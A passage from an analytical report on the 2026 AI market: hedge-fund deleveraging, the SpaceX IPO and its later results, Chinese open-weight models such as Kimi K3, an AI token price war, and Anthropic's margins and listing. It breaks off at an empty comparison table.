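6. Before the market opened on 30 July, the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market price, and the fund repaid its lenders.

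An example shows why the third and fourth steps repeat. A fund has $100 of its own, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least 40% of the shares' value. If the shares fall 30%, they are worth $140, and only $40 of that belongs to the fund. To get back to 40%, the fund has to sell $40 of shares and repay part of the loan. If that sale pushes the price down another 5%, the fund's own money shrinks to $35 and it has to sell another $7.50 of shares.

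Reuters confirmed that the AI-focused hedge fund lost 67% in July and had to unwind most of a $16 billion portfolio of listed shares (*Citadel steps in to rescue AI-focused hedge fund after massive losses*, carried by Dunya News, 2026). Reuters says Citadel acquired only a portion of the holdings, while The Next Web says it took them all.

The reported borrowing is harder to believe. Roytburg cites three to four dollars borrowed for every dollar of capital. At that level, a 20–25% fall in the shares the fund held would have wiped it out. Its largest known holdings fell further, so the ratio probably applied to only part of the portfolio.

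Forced selling can't explain most of July's fall. The $16 billion portfolio was worth less than 1% of the value that chipmakers lost. The chip index had already fallen 18% by 17 July, and a week later Aschenbrenner was still inviting clients to put in more cash. The sales probably made the last few days worse. After Citadel stepped in, the index rose 8.3% in two days, which reduced its loss for the month from about 27% to 21%. This suggests that forced selling added roughly six percentage points to the loss at most, though Amazon's and Microsoft's spending plans may also have caused some of the rebound.

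### Whether the SpaceX IPO drew money out of other shares

Investors paid $86 billion for SpaceX's new shares, and some of them presumably sold other shares to pay for them. Rapley (2026), in *Did SpaceX puncture the AI bubble?*, wrote that listings of this size had always risked drawing enough money out of the market to set off a correction. According to Goldman Sachs, when a large company first sells less than 10% of its shares, the portion investors can trade typically grows to about 46% within a year. Its strategists expected this to bring roughly $1 trillion of additional shares to market by 2027 (Fortune, 2026). Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, considered such fears exaggerated, according to Invezz's *As Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI IPO hype builds, markets face liquidity questions* (2026).

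The timing doesn't fit the idea that SpaceX drew money out of chip shares. The chip index set its record ten days after SpaceX began trading, and investors put about $12 billion into funds that hold chip shares in the two weeks around the IPO. They withdrew about $11 billion in the week to 24 June, but SpaceX shares were also falling by then, so enthusiasm for SpaceX is unlikely to be why.

Chip shares had also dropped before the IPO. The Nasdaq fell 4% on 5 June, and on 9 June Brian Jacobsen of Annex Wealth Management described SpaceX as one of the "shiny new toys" pulling money out of technology shares (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street dumped nearly $1 trillion in tech stocks by midday*). But the 5 June fall followed a strong jobs report that raised interest-rate expectations, and chipmakers led the rebound on the next trading day (Roytburg, 2026, *The AI trade’s worst day in a year became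 a buying opportunity*).

Axios' *SpaceX IPO tests depth of retail investors' pockets* (2026) tested the idea more directly. The research firm Vanda had noticed small investors selling individual shares three days running, for the first time since March 2020, and suggested that they might be saving up for the big AI listings. If they were, shares popular with small investors should have fallen more than others. Axios looked at S&P 500 companies in which large institutions own relatively little of the stock and found no such pattern. The test was a simple regression on a few days of data from before the IPO, so it can't rule out a later effect. JPMorgan's Arun Jain thought small investors were just cutting their losses on falling technology shares.

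The sums were also small. Individual investors bought a net $369.8 million of SpaceX shares in the first three trading days, according to Oninvest. When SpaceX joined the Nasdaq 100, JPMorgan expected index funds to buy $4.3 billion of its shares. Funds tracking that index hold more than $800 billion, according to Quartz (2026), so they had to sell only about half a percent of their other holdings to pay for the shares. SpaceX also planned to spend much of its IPO money on AI computing, so some of it would reach chipmakers as revenue.

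The argument is more plausible if it covers share sales by AI companies in general, with SpaceX as one large seller among several. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in the United States in July, and Alphabet had been selling shares on an even larger scale. When many AI companies sell new shares within a few months, they compete for the same investors, and prices may have to fall to attract enough of them. But investors still had money to invest, and individuals put a record $12 billion into chip funds in the last week of July.

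### A general repricing or a correction in the most inflated shares

At the end of July, all 30 shares in the chip index were below their 22 June prices, and more than half had lost at least 25%. The selling extended to South Korea, where the main share index, about half of which is Samsung and SK Hynix, fell 34% in 25 trading days. The research firm Capital Economics had warned in late June that the AI rally might be approaching its "final stages", according to Fortune (2026). Like Schiff, it thought there was a bubble, but it expected the S&P 500 to rise another 12% by the end of the year before collapsing.

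Nvidia is the best evidence against a general repricing. Its chips do most of the computing in AI data centres, so it would be among the first to suffer if spending stopped, yet its shares rose in July. (They were still below their 22 June price because they had lost more in the last week of June than they regained in July.) Analysts also continued to forecast rising profits at Nvidia and Broadcom.

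On balance, the narrower explanation fits July better. Investors turned against companies whose shares had multiplied in a few months or whose profits depended on a shortage, while shares in the company at the centre of the AI boom fell much less. Schiff's phrase "AI stocks" is too broad to describe that pattern, although the correction was still large, at $2.2 trillion.

SpaceX's second slide looks more like the fall in chipmakers' shares than the fall in the wider market. Even on 28 July, the Nasdaq 100 closed only 9.5% below its record of 2 June, too small a fall to account for SpaceX's. The chip index had lost 18% by 17 July, and SpaceX fell about as far as Intel over the whole month.

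But SpaceX shares didn't closely track chip shares. On the first two trading days of July, SpaceX lost 5%, less than half as much as the chip index. When chip shares rebounded at the end of the month, SpaceX ended July below its low of the 27th. Rocket Lab, a launch company with little connection to AI, had lost 33.5% by 17 July, so some of SpaceX's decline may have come from investors losing interest in space companies.

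## Whether cheap Chinese models take profits from American AI companies

Schiff's warning depends on competition preventing AI companies from keeping much of the money AI makes. On 20 July he named the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a source of that competition. Chip shares are a poor test of this idea, because a company can buy more chips every year and still lose money on what it sells with them. The prices AI companies charge and the profits they make are better evidence.

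### What Moonshot released in July

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released its K3 model on 16 July, near the end of SpaceX's slide to $120. According to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. At first, customers could use it only through online services. Moonshot released the parameters on 27 July, Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.

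Moonshot AI's licence lets a company run K3 for its own staff without paying. A business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its total revenue passes $20 million in twelve months.

AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, and output costs more than input. The prices below come from Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and the test scores come from *Kimi K3*, the technical summary that Moonshot AI published with the model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the strongest American models in Moonshot's comparison.

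| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $3 | $10 | $5 |
| Price per million output tokens | $15 | $50 | $30 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| Very hard exam questions, no tools (HLE-Full) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| Software tasks (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Long software projects (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
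| Office work, as a rating (GDPval-AA v2) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |

K3 beat Fable 5 on three of the nine coding tests in the summary and beat Sol on seven. Moonshot chose the tests, ran several itself and wrote one. It disclosed that Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may have lowered Fable 5's score on that test. Moonshot concluded that K3 still trailed both American models overall, which seems fair.

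K3 was less of a bargain than its token prices suggest, because models use different numbers of tokens to do the same job, and at launch K3 always ran at maximum effort. *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, published by The Decoder, put K3's cost at about $0.94 per task, similar to Sol's. Sol's output tokens cost twice as much, so K3 must have used many more tokens. K3 also cost more than three times as much per token as Moonshot's previous model, K2.7.

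The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that K3 "commoditizes frontier models", because most customers wouldn't pay 10 to 20 times more for a slightly better one. But Fable 5 cost only 3.3 times as much per token as K3. Other Chinese models were much cheaper. A million output tokens from DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 87 cents, against $50 for Fable 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026).

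K3 first hurt investors in Moonshot's Chinese rivals. Zhipu's shares fell 28% on 17 July, when the news reached the Chinese market, and another 20% on the next trading day. MiniMax's shares fell 16% on 17 July. The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 argued in *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达* that companies selling models had more to fear from K3 than Nvidia did.

### A price cut in numbers

Suppose an AI company sells 1,000 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million. Electricity and other running costs are $4 per million. The company spends $3 billion a year on training new models, regardless of how many tokens it sells. It also spends $2 billion a year on the chips that serve its customers. Gross profit here means revenue minus running costs.

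A rival then forces the price down to $6.

| | Before the cut | Price cut, same use | Price cut, use triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10bn | $6bn | $18bn |
| Running costs | $4bn | $4bn | $12bn |
| Gross profit | $6bn | $2bn | $6bn |
| Training | $3bn | $3bn | $3bn |
| Chips | $2bn | $2bn | $6bn |
| Profit | $1bn | −$3bn | −$3bn |

The price fell by 40%, but gross profit on each million tokens fell by two-thirds, from $6 to $2. Use has to triple to restore the original gross profit. In general, use must grow by a factor of (old price − running cost) ÷ (new price − running cost). A 20% price cut would require 50% more use. After a 60% cut, the price would only cover running costs, so no increase in use could restore the gross profit.

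Tripling use doesn't reduce this company's loss, because it needs three times as many chips to meet the demand. Each additional million tokens adds $2 of gross profit but requires $2 of chips. The company ends up with $18 billion of revenue and the same $3 billion loss, while its chip supplier gains the extra sales.

Use doesn't have to grow as much if costs also fall. If better software and newer chips cut running costs from $4 to $2 while the price drops to $6, use has to grow by only half to keep profits the same. Most of the argument about AI profits is about whether costs fall faster than prices, and outsiders can see prices much more easily than costs.

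### Price cuts from July to October

American AI prices fell. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the changes by date, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the October prices for Sol, Opus and Kimi. In each pair of prices, the first is for a million input tokens and the second is for a million output tokens.

| Model line | Summer price | Later price | Change in output price |
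|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 (30 July) | −80% |
| OpenAI Sol | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6) | $2 / $10 (GPT-6.1, October) | −67% |
| Moonshot Kimi | $3 / $15 (K3) | $2 / $10 (K3.1 Pro, October) | −33% |
| Anthropic Opus | $5 / $25 (Opus 5) | $4 / $20 (Opus 5.5, October) | −20% |
| Anthropic Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $2 / $10 | None |

The table includes Sonnet 5 because Anthropic had planned to raise its price but dropped the plan in August. The fall in Sol's price probably overstates the pressure on OpenAI's best products. By October OpenAI also sold GPT-6 Astra, which Moonshot chose for its comparison, so Sol may have become a lower-tier model.

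*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) attributes much of the price cutting to Chinese competition, and that looks right for the cheapest models. Woolf reproduces an OpenAI chart comparing quality with cost per task, on which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro without its 80% price cut. After the cut, OpenAI needed five times as much use of Luna to earn the same revenue from it. Either OpenAI's margin over Luna's running costs had been at least 80% of the old price, or it was now selling Luna at a loss.

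K3 itself can't have started the price war. The day before its release, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering cutting the price of its flagship software by 75%, and named Anthropic's Claude as a target alongside the Chinese models. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their main models within hours of each other, according to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026). *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic in October, when both were preparing to go public and needed to show investors a sustainable business.

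Schiff's argument also applies to competition between American companies, since Anthropic's shareholders would be no better off losing profits to OpenAI than to Moonshot.

### American companies that run Chinese models

The Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen found that American startups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their three examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

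Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer. This is almost exactly the outcome Schiff's argument needs, since nobody makes a profit from selling the model. (The American company that owns the servers still gets paid.)

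Competition among hosts pushes prices down further. In early October, ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies offering K3. One of them, Relace, charged $0.65 per million input tokens and $13 per million output tokens. A job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $1.95 there, compared with $4.50 at Moonshot's launch price. The gap is much smaller for coding, where Moonshot says that over 90% of the input repeats earlier text and qualifies for a discount. With 90% of the input discounted, the same job would cost about $1.77 at Relace and $2.07 at Moonshot.

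Companies also mix models. Cursor put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and at $1,339 when it split the work between its own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Cursor sells the cheaper method, so it had a reason to pick a flattering example. Still, the result suggests how an American developer can lose most of its revenue from a customer without losing the customer.

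Nobody knows how much revenue American developers have lost this way. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says much of the use is hard to track, and three companies can't establish a national trend. The chairmen also wanted to restrict these models, which gave them a reason to stress how far the models had spread. China's commerce ministry had the opposite interest but made a similar point, saying that nearly 200 American startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access (translation by the research centre CSET).

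The low prices may not last either. The House committee says leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, rely on state funds and subsidised computing, and are starting to require large commercial users to pay for licences. K3's licence and higher price fit that description. However, a company that has already downloaded a model can keep running it, so Chinese developers can raise prices only on models that are better than the ones they have given away.

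### Chip limits and the length of the American lead

An American developer can charge a high price while its model does things that cheaper ones can't. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and rivals match it after six months. To recover the training cost before then, the developer has to earn back $500 million a month. A nine-month lead would reduce that to about $333 million a month.

The American lead in 2026 was some months long and varied by task. In September, according to the House committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on its general index, above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1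 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected K3.1 Pro to become the best open-weight model once Moonshot released the parameters, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

The United States then made it harder for Chinese developers to keep up. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which avoided the limits on importing them. Since 19 November, the United States has imposed licensing requirements meant to restrict that access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely.

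American developers were also getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In July a White House official had said Moonshot may have used a covert platform to distil models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). Zhipu missed its November date for a new flagship model partly because of the stronger defences, one of The Business Times' sources said, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap between Chinese and American models at up to nine months.

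This is good news for American profit margins, but its effect is easy to overestimate. The sources describe what Moonshot would lose if its access ended completely, which hadn't happened. Zhipu responded to the delay by releasing a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size, and cheaper models are what worry American sellers. Even if Moonshot slowed down, OpenAI and Anthropic could still undercut each other on price.

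### What happened to Anthropic's margin

The best available evidence on margins is the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October. The company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic's S-1*). Revenue that quarter was 1,368% higher than a year earlier and computing costs were 300% higher, so each dollar of computing brought in nearly four times as much revenue as a year earlier. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

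Those figures end in June, before K3 and most of the price cuts, so the third quarter is a better test. Anthropic's top model was among the most expensive on the market, but its margins did not fall. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left after most of the costs of running the business, was 11%, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The margin had been 10% in the first half of the year.

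Revenue growth slowed to 45% from the second quarter to the third, after revenue more than doubled in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to OpenAI and other rivals having better models for a while, and to customers disliking some of Anthropic's releases. Chinese models may have contributed, but customers leaving for a better product doesn't show that AI has become a commodity.

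An 11% margin, about $1.8 billion for the quarter, also gives Anthropic little protection against falling prices. If it had charged 20% less for everything, with the same use and costs, it would have lost $1.5 billion. It has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing over the coming years, and will have to pay for much of that whatever happens to its prices. Anthropic is only one company, and probably the most successful one. OpenAI isn't expected to list before 2027, so no public prospectus showed how the price war had affected its margins.

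The evidence up to October supports only part of Schiff's argument. Competition cut prices sharply, especially for simple work, but Anthropic's costs per token fell fast enough to keep pace. If they hadn't fallen, the price cuts would have done far more damage, even with the same revenue growth.

### Chip owners, and SpaceX's place among them

Defenders of AI shares reply that people use more AI when it gets cheaper, so the owners of chips and data centres gain even if the sellers of models lose. In the worked example, the chip supplier's sales tripled. Free models can have the same effect. K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory at the precision Moonshot uses, and Dell offers the model for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. In late November, one of these chips rented for $7.19 an hour. At that rate, a customer would pay about $500,000 a year to rent eight, whether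 or not the model is free.

Anthropic's growth is consistent with the reply. Its revenue rose 45% in a quarter when it raised prices little, if at all, so its customers must have been using a lot more AI or moving to more expensive models. But some companies responded to large AI bills by capping what employees could spend, and a customer who saves 80% on a task may well keep the money instead of buying more AI. The chip owners' gains, like those of the suppliers Eisman preferred, last only while their customers can raise money.

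The American limits have also done some harm to chip owners. The hourly rent for a B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, as data centres in Asia looked for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

Cheap Chinese models could both hurt and help SpaceX. It sells its own model, Grok, and *値下げ合戦の裏で「実は割高」に？* (2026), from the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch, lists its AI business with Meta and OpenAI among the companies that cut token prices in July. It also rents out computing power, under the contracts with Anthropic and Google worth about $26 billion a year. Since August it has owned Cursor, which saves money by using cheaper models, including Chinese ones. Most of SpaceX's contracted revenue comes from renting out computing power, so it should gain from anything that makes the world use more computing.

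But SpaceX's largest tenant, Anthropic, sells models. At the full rate, it pays SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter, about twice Anthropic's own adjusted operating profit for the third quarter. Anthropic could leave at 90 days' notice if a price war made it cut back, or if rents fell and it found cheaper chips elsewhere.

Investors in June were also paying for much more than SpaceX's rental business, because most of the market the company claimed in its prospectus was business software. Cheap models probably help the rental business but hurt the software business that investors expected SpaceX to build.

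## What happened to prices and profits from August to December 2026

Schiff wrote on 20 July that the AI bubble had "likely already popped", and on 28 July that the SpaceX IPO seemed to have marked the bubble's peak. Both claims were specific enough to check within a few months. By early December, SpaceX had published two sets of results, billions of its locked-up shares had become tradable, and Anthropic had gone public.

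### SpaceX's second quarter

SpaceX published its first results as a public company on 4 August. Revenue for April to June was $7.8 billion, up 92% from a year earlier and 14.6% more than analysts had forecast, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported a net loss of $541 million, less than half what analysts had expected. The AI segment's revenue had been almost flat at the start of the year but tripled to $2.6 billion in a single quarter. New contracts to rent out computing power brought in $1.6 billion of that, according to SpaceX (2026).

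The shares fell 11% anyway, according to the headline of The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. They had ended July at $108.37, so the fall took them below $100 unless they had risen by about 4% in the first days of August. SiliconANGLE attributed the fall to capital spending, which was $18.4 billion when analysts had expected about $13 billion. The AI segment accounted for $15.8 billion of that spending.

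SpaceX shares fell after a quarter in which customers had bought more than expected, so weak demand for AI doesn't easily explain the drop. It fits the July worry about how much companies were spending to meet that demand.

### The third quarter

The next results, on 20 October, were much better. Revenue rose 161% from a year earlier to $14.58 billion, and SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company. AI revenue rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion over the same period, overtaking Starlink's. SpaceX had by then renamed the AI segment "Super Intelligence" (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

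| 2026 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $0.8bn | $2.6bn | $7.6bn |
| Connectivity revenue | $3.3bn | $4.3bn | $5.3bn |
| Space revenue | $0.6bn | $1.0bn | $1.8bn |
| AI operating result | −$2.5bn | −$1.3bn | +$0.4bn |
| Connectivity operating result | +$1.2bn | +$1.7bn | +$2.4bn |
| Space operating result | −$0.7bn | −$0.5bn | About zero |
| Total operating result | −$1.9bn | −$0.1bn | +$2.8bn |
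| Net result | −$4.3bn | −$0.5bn | +$4.4bn |
| Capital spending on AI | $7.7bn | $15.8bn | $16.4bn |
| Total capital spending | $10.1bn | $18.4bn | $19.6bn |

The AI segment brought in 52% of revenue but only 15% of operating income ($431 million), and Starlink was still funding nearly everything else. The AI segment's operating margin was less than 6%, compared with 45% for the connectivity segment.

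The AI segment's thin profit probably combines a profit in one business with a loss in another. Renting out data centres may already be quite profitable, with the profit being spent on Grok. In the second quarter, the direct cost of the segment's revenue was $1.1 billion, while research and development cost $2.2 billion, much of it for computing infrastructure. SpaceX might earn far more if it stopped developing Grok, but it would lose much of the AI software business that investors had paid for.

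SpaceX also had yet to record much of the depreciation on its AI spending, because a lot of capacity was still under construction. It spent about $40 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026. Spread over five years, that is $2 billion of depreciation a quarter, more than four times the AI segment's third-quarter operating income.

Starlink had a good quarter apart from subscriber growth. Its revenue growth rose from 66% to 69%, which supports the view of Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, that the business "looks to be accelerating" (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses*). But it added 1.6 million subscribers, slightly fewer than in the previous quarter and well short of the 2.29 million analysts had predicted.

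### Why net income was higher than operating income

SpaceX's net income in the third quarter was $4.4 billion, but its operating income was only $2.79 billion. Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net income also counts interest, investment gains and losses, and tax, which usually make it smaller than operating income. About $1.6 billion of SpaceX's net income therefore came from something other than rockets, satellites and data centres.

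Gerut gives both figures without explaining the difference, but interest can account for some of it. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, which would earn about $1 billion a quarter at 4% a year. It paid $629 million in interest in the second quarter. If its payments stayed near that level, net interest added roughly $0.4 billion, and the other $1.2 billion must have come from investment gains, tax credits or similar items, which are unlikely to recur every quarter.

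(Gerut also puts the loss a year earlier at $5.5 billion. It was $1.1 billion, according to *Earnings call transcript* (2026), and $5.5 billion is the size of the improvement.)

The same caution applies to the losses that SpaceX's critics cited in July, because $2.3 billion of the $4.3 billion net loss in the first quarter came from outside operations. Between the first quarter and the third, SpaceX's net income improved by $8.7 billion and its operating income by $4.7 billion. Operating income is the better guide to the business, and its improvement was still a very fast turnaround.

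### Who was paying for the computing power

SpaceX makes its AI money mainly by renting data centre capacity to Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*. The article gives no breakdown by customer, but the contracts allow an estimate.

In the second quarter, a buyer listed as "Customer B" in SpaceX's filing accounted for 19.5% of all revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web takes the buyer to be Anthropic, which must be right if the new contracts brought in only $1.6 billion in total. At its full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, which would be half of the AI segment's third-quarter revenue and 26% of SpaceX's total. Google's full rate would add $2.76 billion, bringing the two companies' combined share of AI revenue to 86%.

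The true share is probably below 86%, because that figure would leave only about $1.05 billion for advertising on X, subscriptions, Reflection and Cursor. The segment was already making almost that much from advertising, subscriptions and its other older business before the purchase of Cursor closed. Google was also probably not paying the full rate for the whole quarter. Between half and 86% of AI revenue came from renting computing power to two companies.

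The firm part of the contracts is also shorter than their headline value suggests. SpaceX reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its new cloud agreements, counting only the period in which neither side can cancel. Anthropic and Google together pay about $2.2 billion a month at the full rate, so the firm part covers between six and seven months.

### What the forecast for early 2027 implies

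SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors on 20 October to expect revenue of $33–37 billion in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Spacex IPO Lockup Expiration Date* (Carter, 2026). The midpoint is 2.4 times third-quarter revenue and more than seven times that of the first quarter of 2026.

Johnsen's forecast changes the July argument about sales multiples. When Schiff posted on 20 July, SpaceX was worth about $1.58 trillion, or 82 times its sales over the previous year. If Johnsen is right, sales will reach a pace of $140 billion a year less than nine months after that post. The July value is only about 11 times that amount, which is still a high multiple.

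The profit is harder to predict. At the third-quarter operating margin of 19%, revenue of $140 billion would produce about $27 billion of operating profit a year, and $21 billion after tax at 21%. The July market value was 75 times that. But nearly all the extra revenue will presumably come from AI, and the result depends heavily on how profitable it is:

| Operating profit on each extra dollar of revenue | Overall margin | Yearly profit after tax | July market value divided by profit |
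|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cents, the AI segment's third-quarter margin | 11% | $12bn | 126 |
| 19 cents, the whole company's margin | 19% | $21bn | 75 |
| 34 cents, what the AI segment gained per extra dollar from the second quarter to the third | 28% | $31bn | 51 |

The last row is plausible because the cost of developing Grok doesn't rise with each new tenant, but the row could turn out to be too optimistic once the new data centres start to depreciate.

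Even $31 billion is far too little to justify the July price by itself. An investor who wanted 10% a year from a $1.7 trillion company needed it to earn about $110 billion in 2031. Profit would have to grow by 47% a year from $21 billion in early 2027. If its margin stayed the same, SpaceX would need revenue of about $730 billion, more than twice Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2030. Musk has predicted revenue of $1 trillion by then.

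Growth at that pace requires a lot of equipment. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that Johnsen said capital spending would roughly double to $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter. That would bring the 2026 total to $83–88 billion, four times the 2025 figure. Gerut reports that analysts had expected about $70 billion, rising to $197 billion in 2028, and that they expected SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. SpaceX had beaten their revenue forecasts, but it also kept spending more than they forecast.

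### SpaceX shares from August to December

SpaceX shares recovered in the autumn and then lost much of the gain. On the day of the third-quarter results, they closed at $147.79, 36% above their price at the end of July, and rose as high as $157.59 that evening. The later prices in the table come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026), except for the last, which comes from Carter.

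| Date (2026) | Price | Against the $135 IPO price | Against the $225.64 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | $160.95 | +19% | −29% |
| 20 July | Just under $120 | −11% | −47% |
| 31 July | $108.37 | −20% | −52% |
| 20 October | $147.79 | +9% | −35% |
| About 28 October | $145.23 | +8% | −36% |
| 27 November, before the opening | $127.44 | −6% | −44% |
| 4 December | $132.01 | −2% | −41% |

EconoTimes reported that SpaceX shares were up 6% on the morning of 27 November. That implies a price of about $120 at the last close before Thanksgiving, the same as when Schiff posted on 20 July. A week after Thanksgiving, the shares were 10% above that price.

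The lock-up releases, which were the main worry in July, were as large as expected. More than 900 million shares became tradable on 6 August (Towfighi, 2026, *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today. Here's what to know*). Smaller releases followed, and then about 1.3 billion shares became tradable on 22 October, two trading days after the third-quarter results. Investors traded around 197 million shares that day, and the price fell about 9%. They had known since May that the release would follow those results, so the fall is decent evidence that extra supply can lower a share's price even when investors expect it.

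Over the whole period, though, the extra supply hurt the share price surprisingly little. SpaceX has about 13.6 billion shares. Some 7.8 billion, including all of Musk's, are locked up into 2027, and up to 797.6 million more are locked up until 8 December. Holders could already sell the remaining shares, roughly 5 billion, compared with 639 million in June. The number of tradable shares had grown almost eightfold since July, yet the price was slightly higher. The third-quarter results probably offset much of the effect of the extra supply.

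The December price of $132 is better evidence of SpaceX's value than any price in June or July, because many early investors and employees could sell by then and buyers were still willing to pay that much.

The shares due for release on 8 December are worth about $105 billion, more than eight days of average trading. They will add about 16% to the shares that can already trade, a smaller increase than October's. According to Carter, the December release would have been only 328.4 million shares if SpaceX's price had been high enough in August to release more of them then.

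At $132.01 SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion, or 56 times its revenue over the four quarters to September. The multiple had been 82 on 20 July. It fell by almost a third even though the share price rose by a tenth, because sales grew faster than the price. Cisco's shareholders waited 25 years for profits to catch up with the price they had paid. SpaceX's sales partly caught up with its share price in under five months, although 56 times revenue is still about twice Cisco's multiple at the peak of the dot-com boom.

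### AI shares after the supposed peak

In early October, gains in AI-linked shares pushed the S&P 500 to a record, and Nvidia's market value approached $6 trillion, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Billionaire CEO*. It had been $5.16 trillion in the spring. This suggests that the bubble had not popped by 20 July, because the large AI companies should have kept losing value if it had.

Nvidia's results help explain why. Its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $96 billion, and it forecast about $108 billion for the following quarter. It also expected the five largest cloud companies to spend $1.3 trillion on capital investment in 2027. Investors who sold in July had worried about what would happen when customers stopped increasing their orders, but by the autumn customers were still increasing them.

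The recovery was less complete than the October record suggests. By 19 October Nvidia's market value was back to $5.21 trillion, almost exactly its spring level. But its sales had grown in the meantime, so investors were paying about 13.5 times annualised revenue, down from about 16 in the spring. Inflation had by then reached 3.7%, and investors saw a 42% chance of a rise in interest rates.

Some people who bought AI shares that autumn thought they were overpriced. Mike Novogratz, who runs the cryptocurrency company Galaxy Digital, called AI the "biggest bubble of our lifetime" at a conference in early October and advised investors to buy. He expected the bubble to end spectacularly but thought it hadn't become spectacular enough yet. He and Schiff could agree completely about what AI shares are worth in the long run, but someone who followed Novogratz's advice would have done the opposite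 of someone who believed the bubble had burst in June. Investors who think like Novogratz were buying partly because they expected others to pay more, which makes the October record weaker evidence of what the shares are worth.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's IPO on 19 November tested whether investors still wanted AI shares. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had first sought. The shares closed up 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

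Within a week the shares had dropped below $83, according to Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reported that by 4 December they were about 45% above $83. That implies a price of about $120 and a market value of roughly $2.2 trillion, well above SpaceX's.

| 4 December 2026 | SpaceX | Anthropic |
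|---|---|---|
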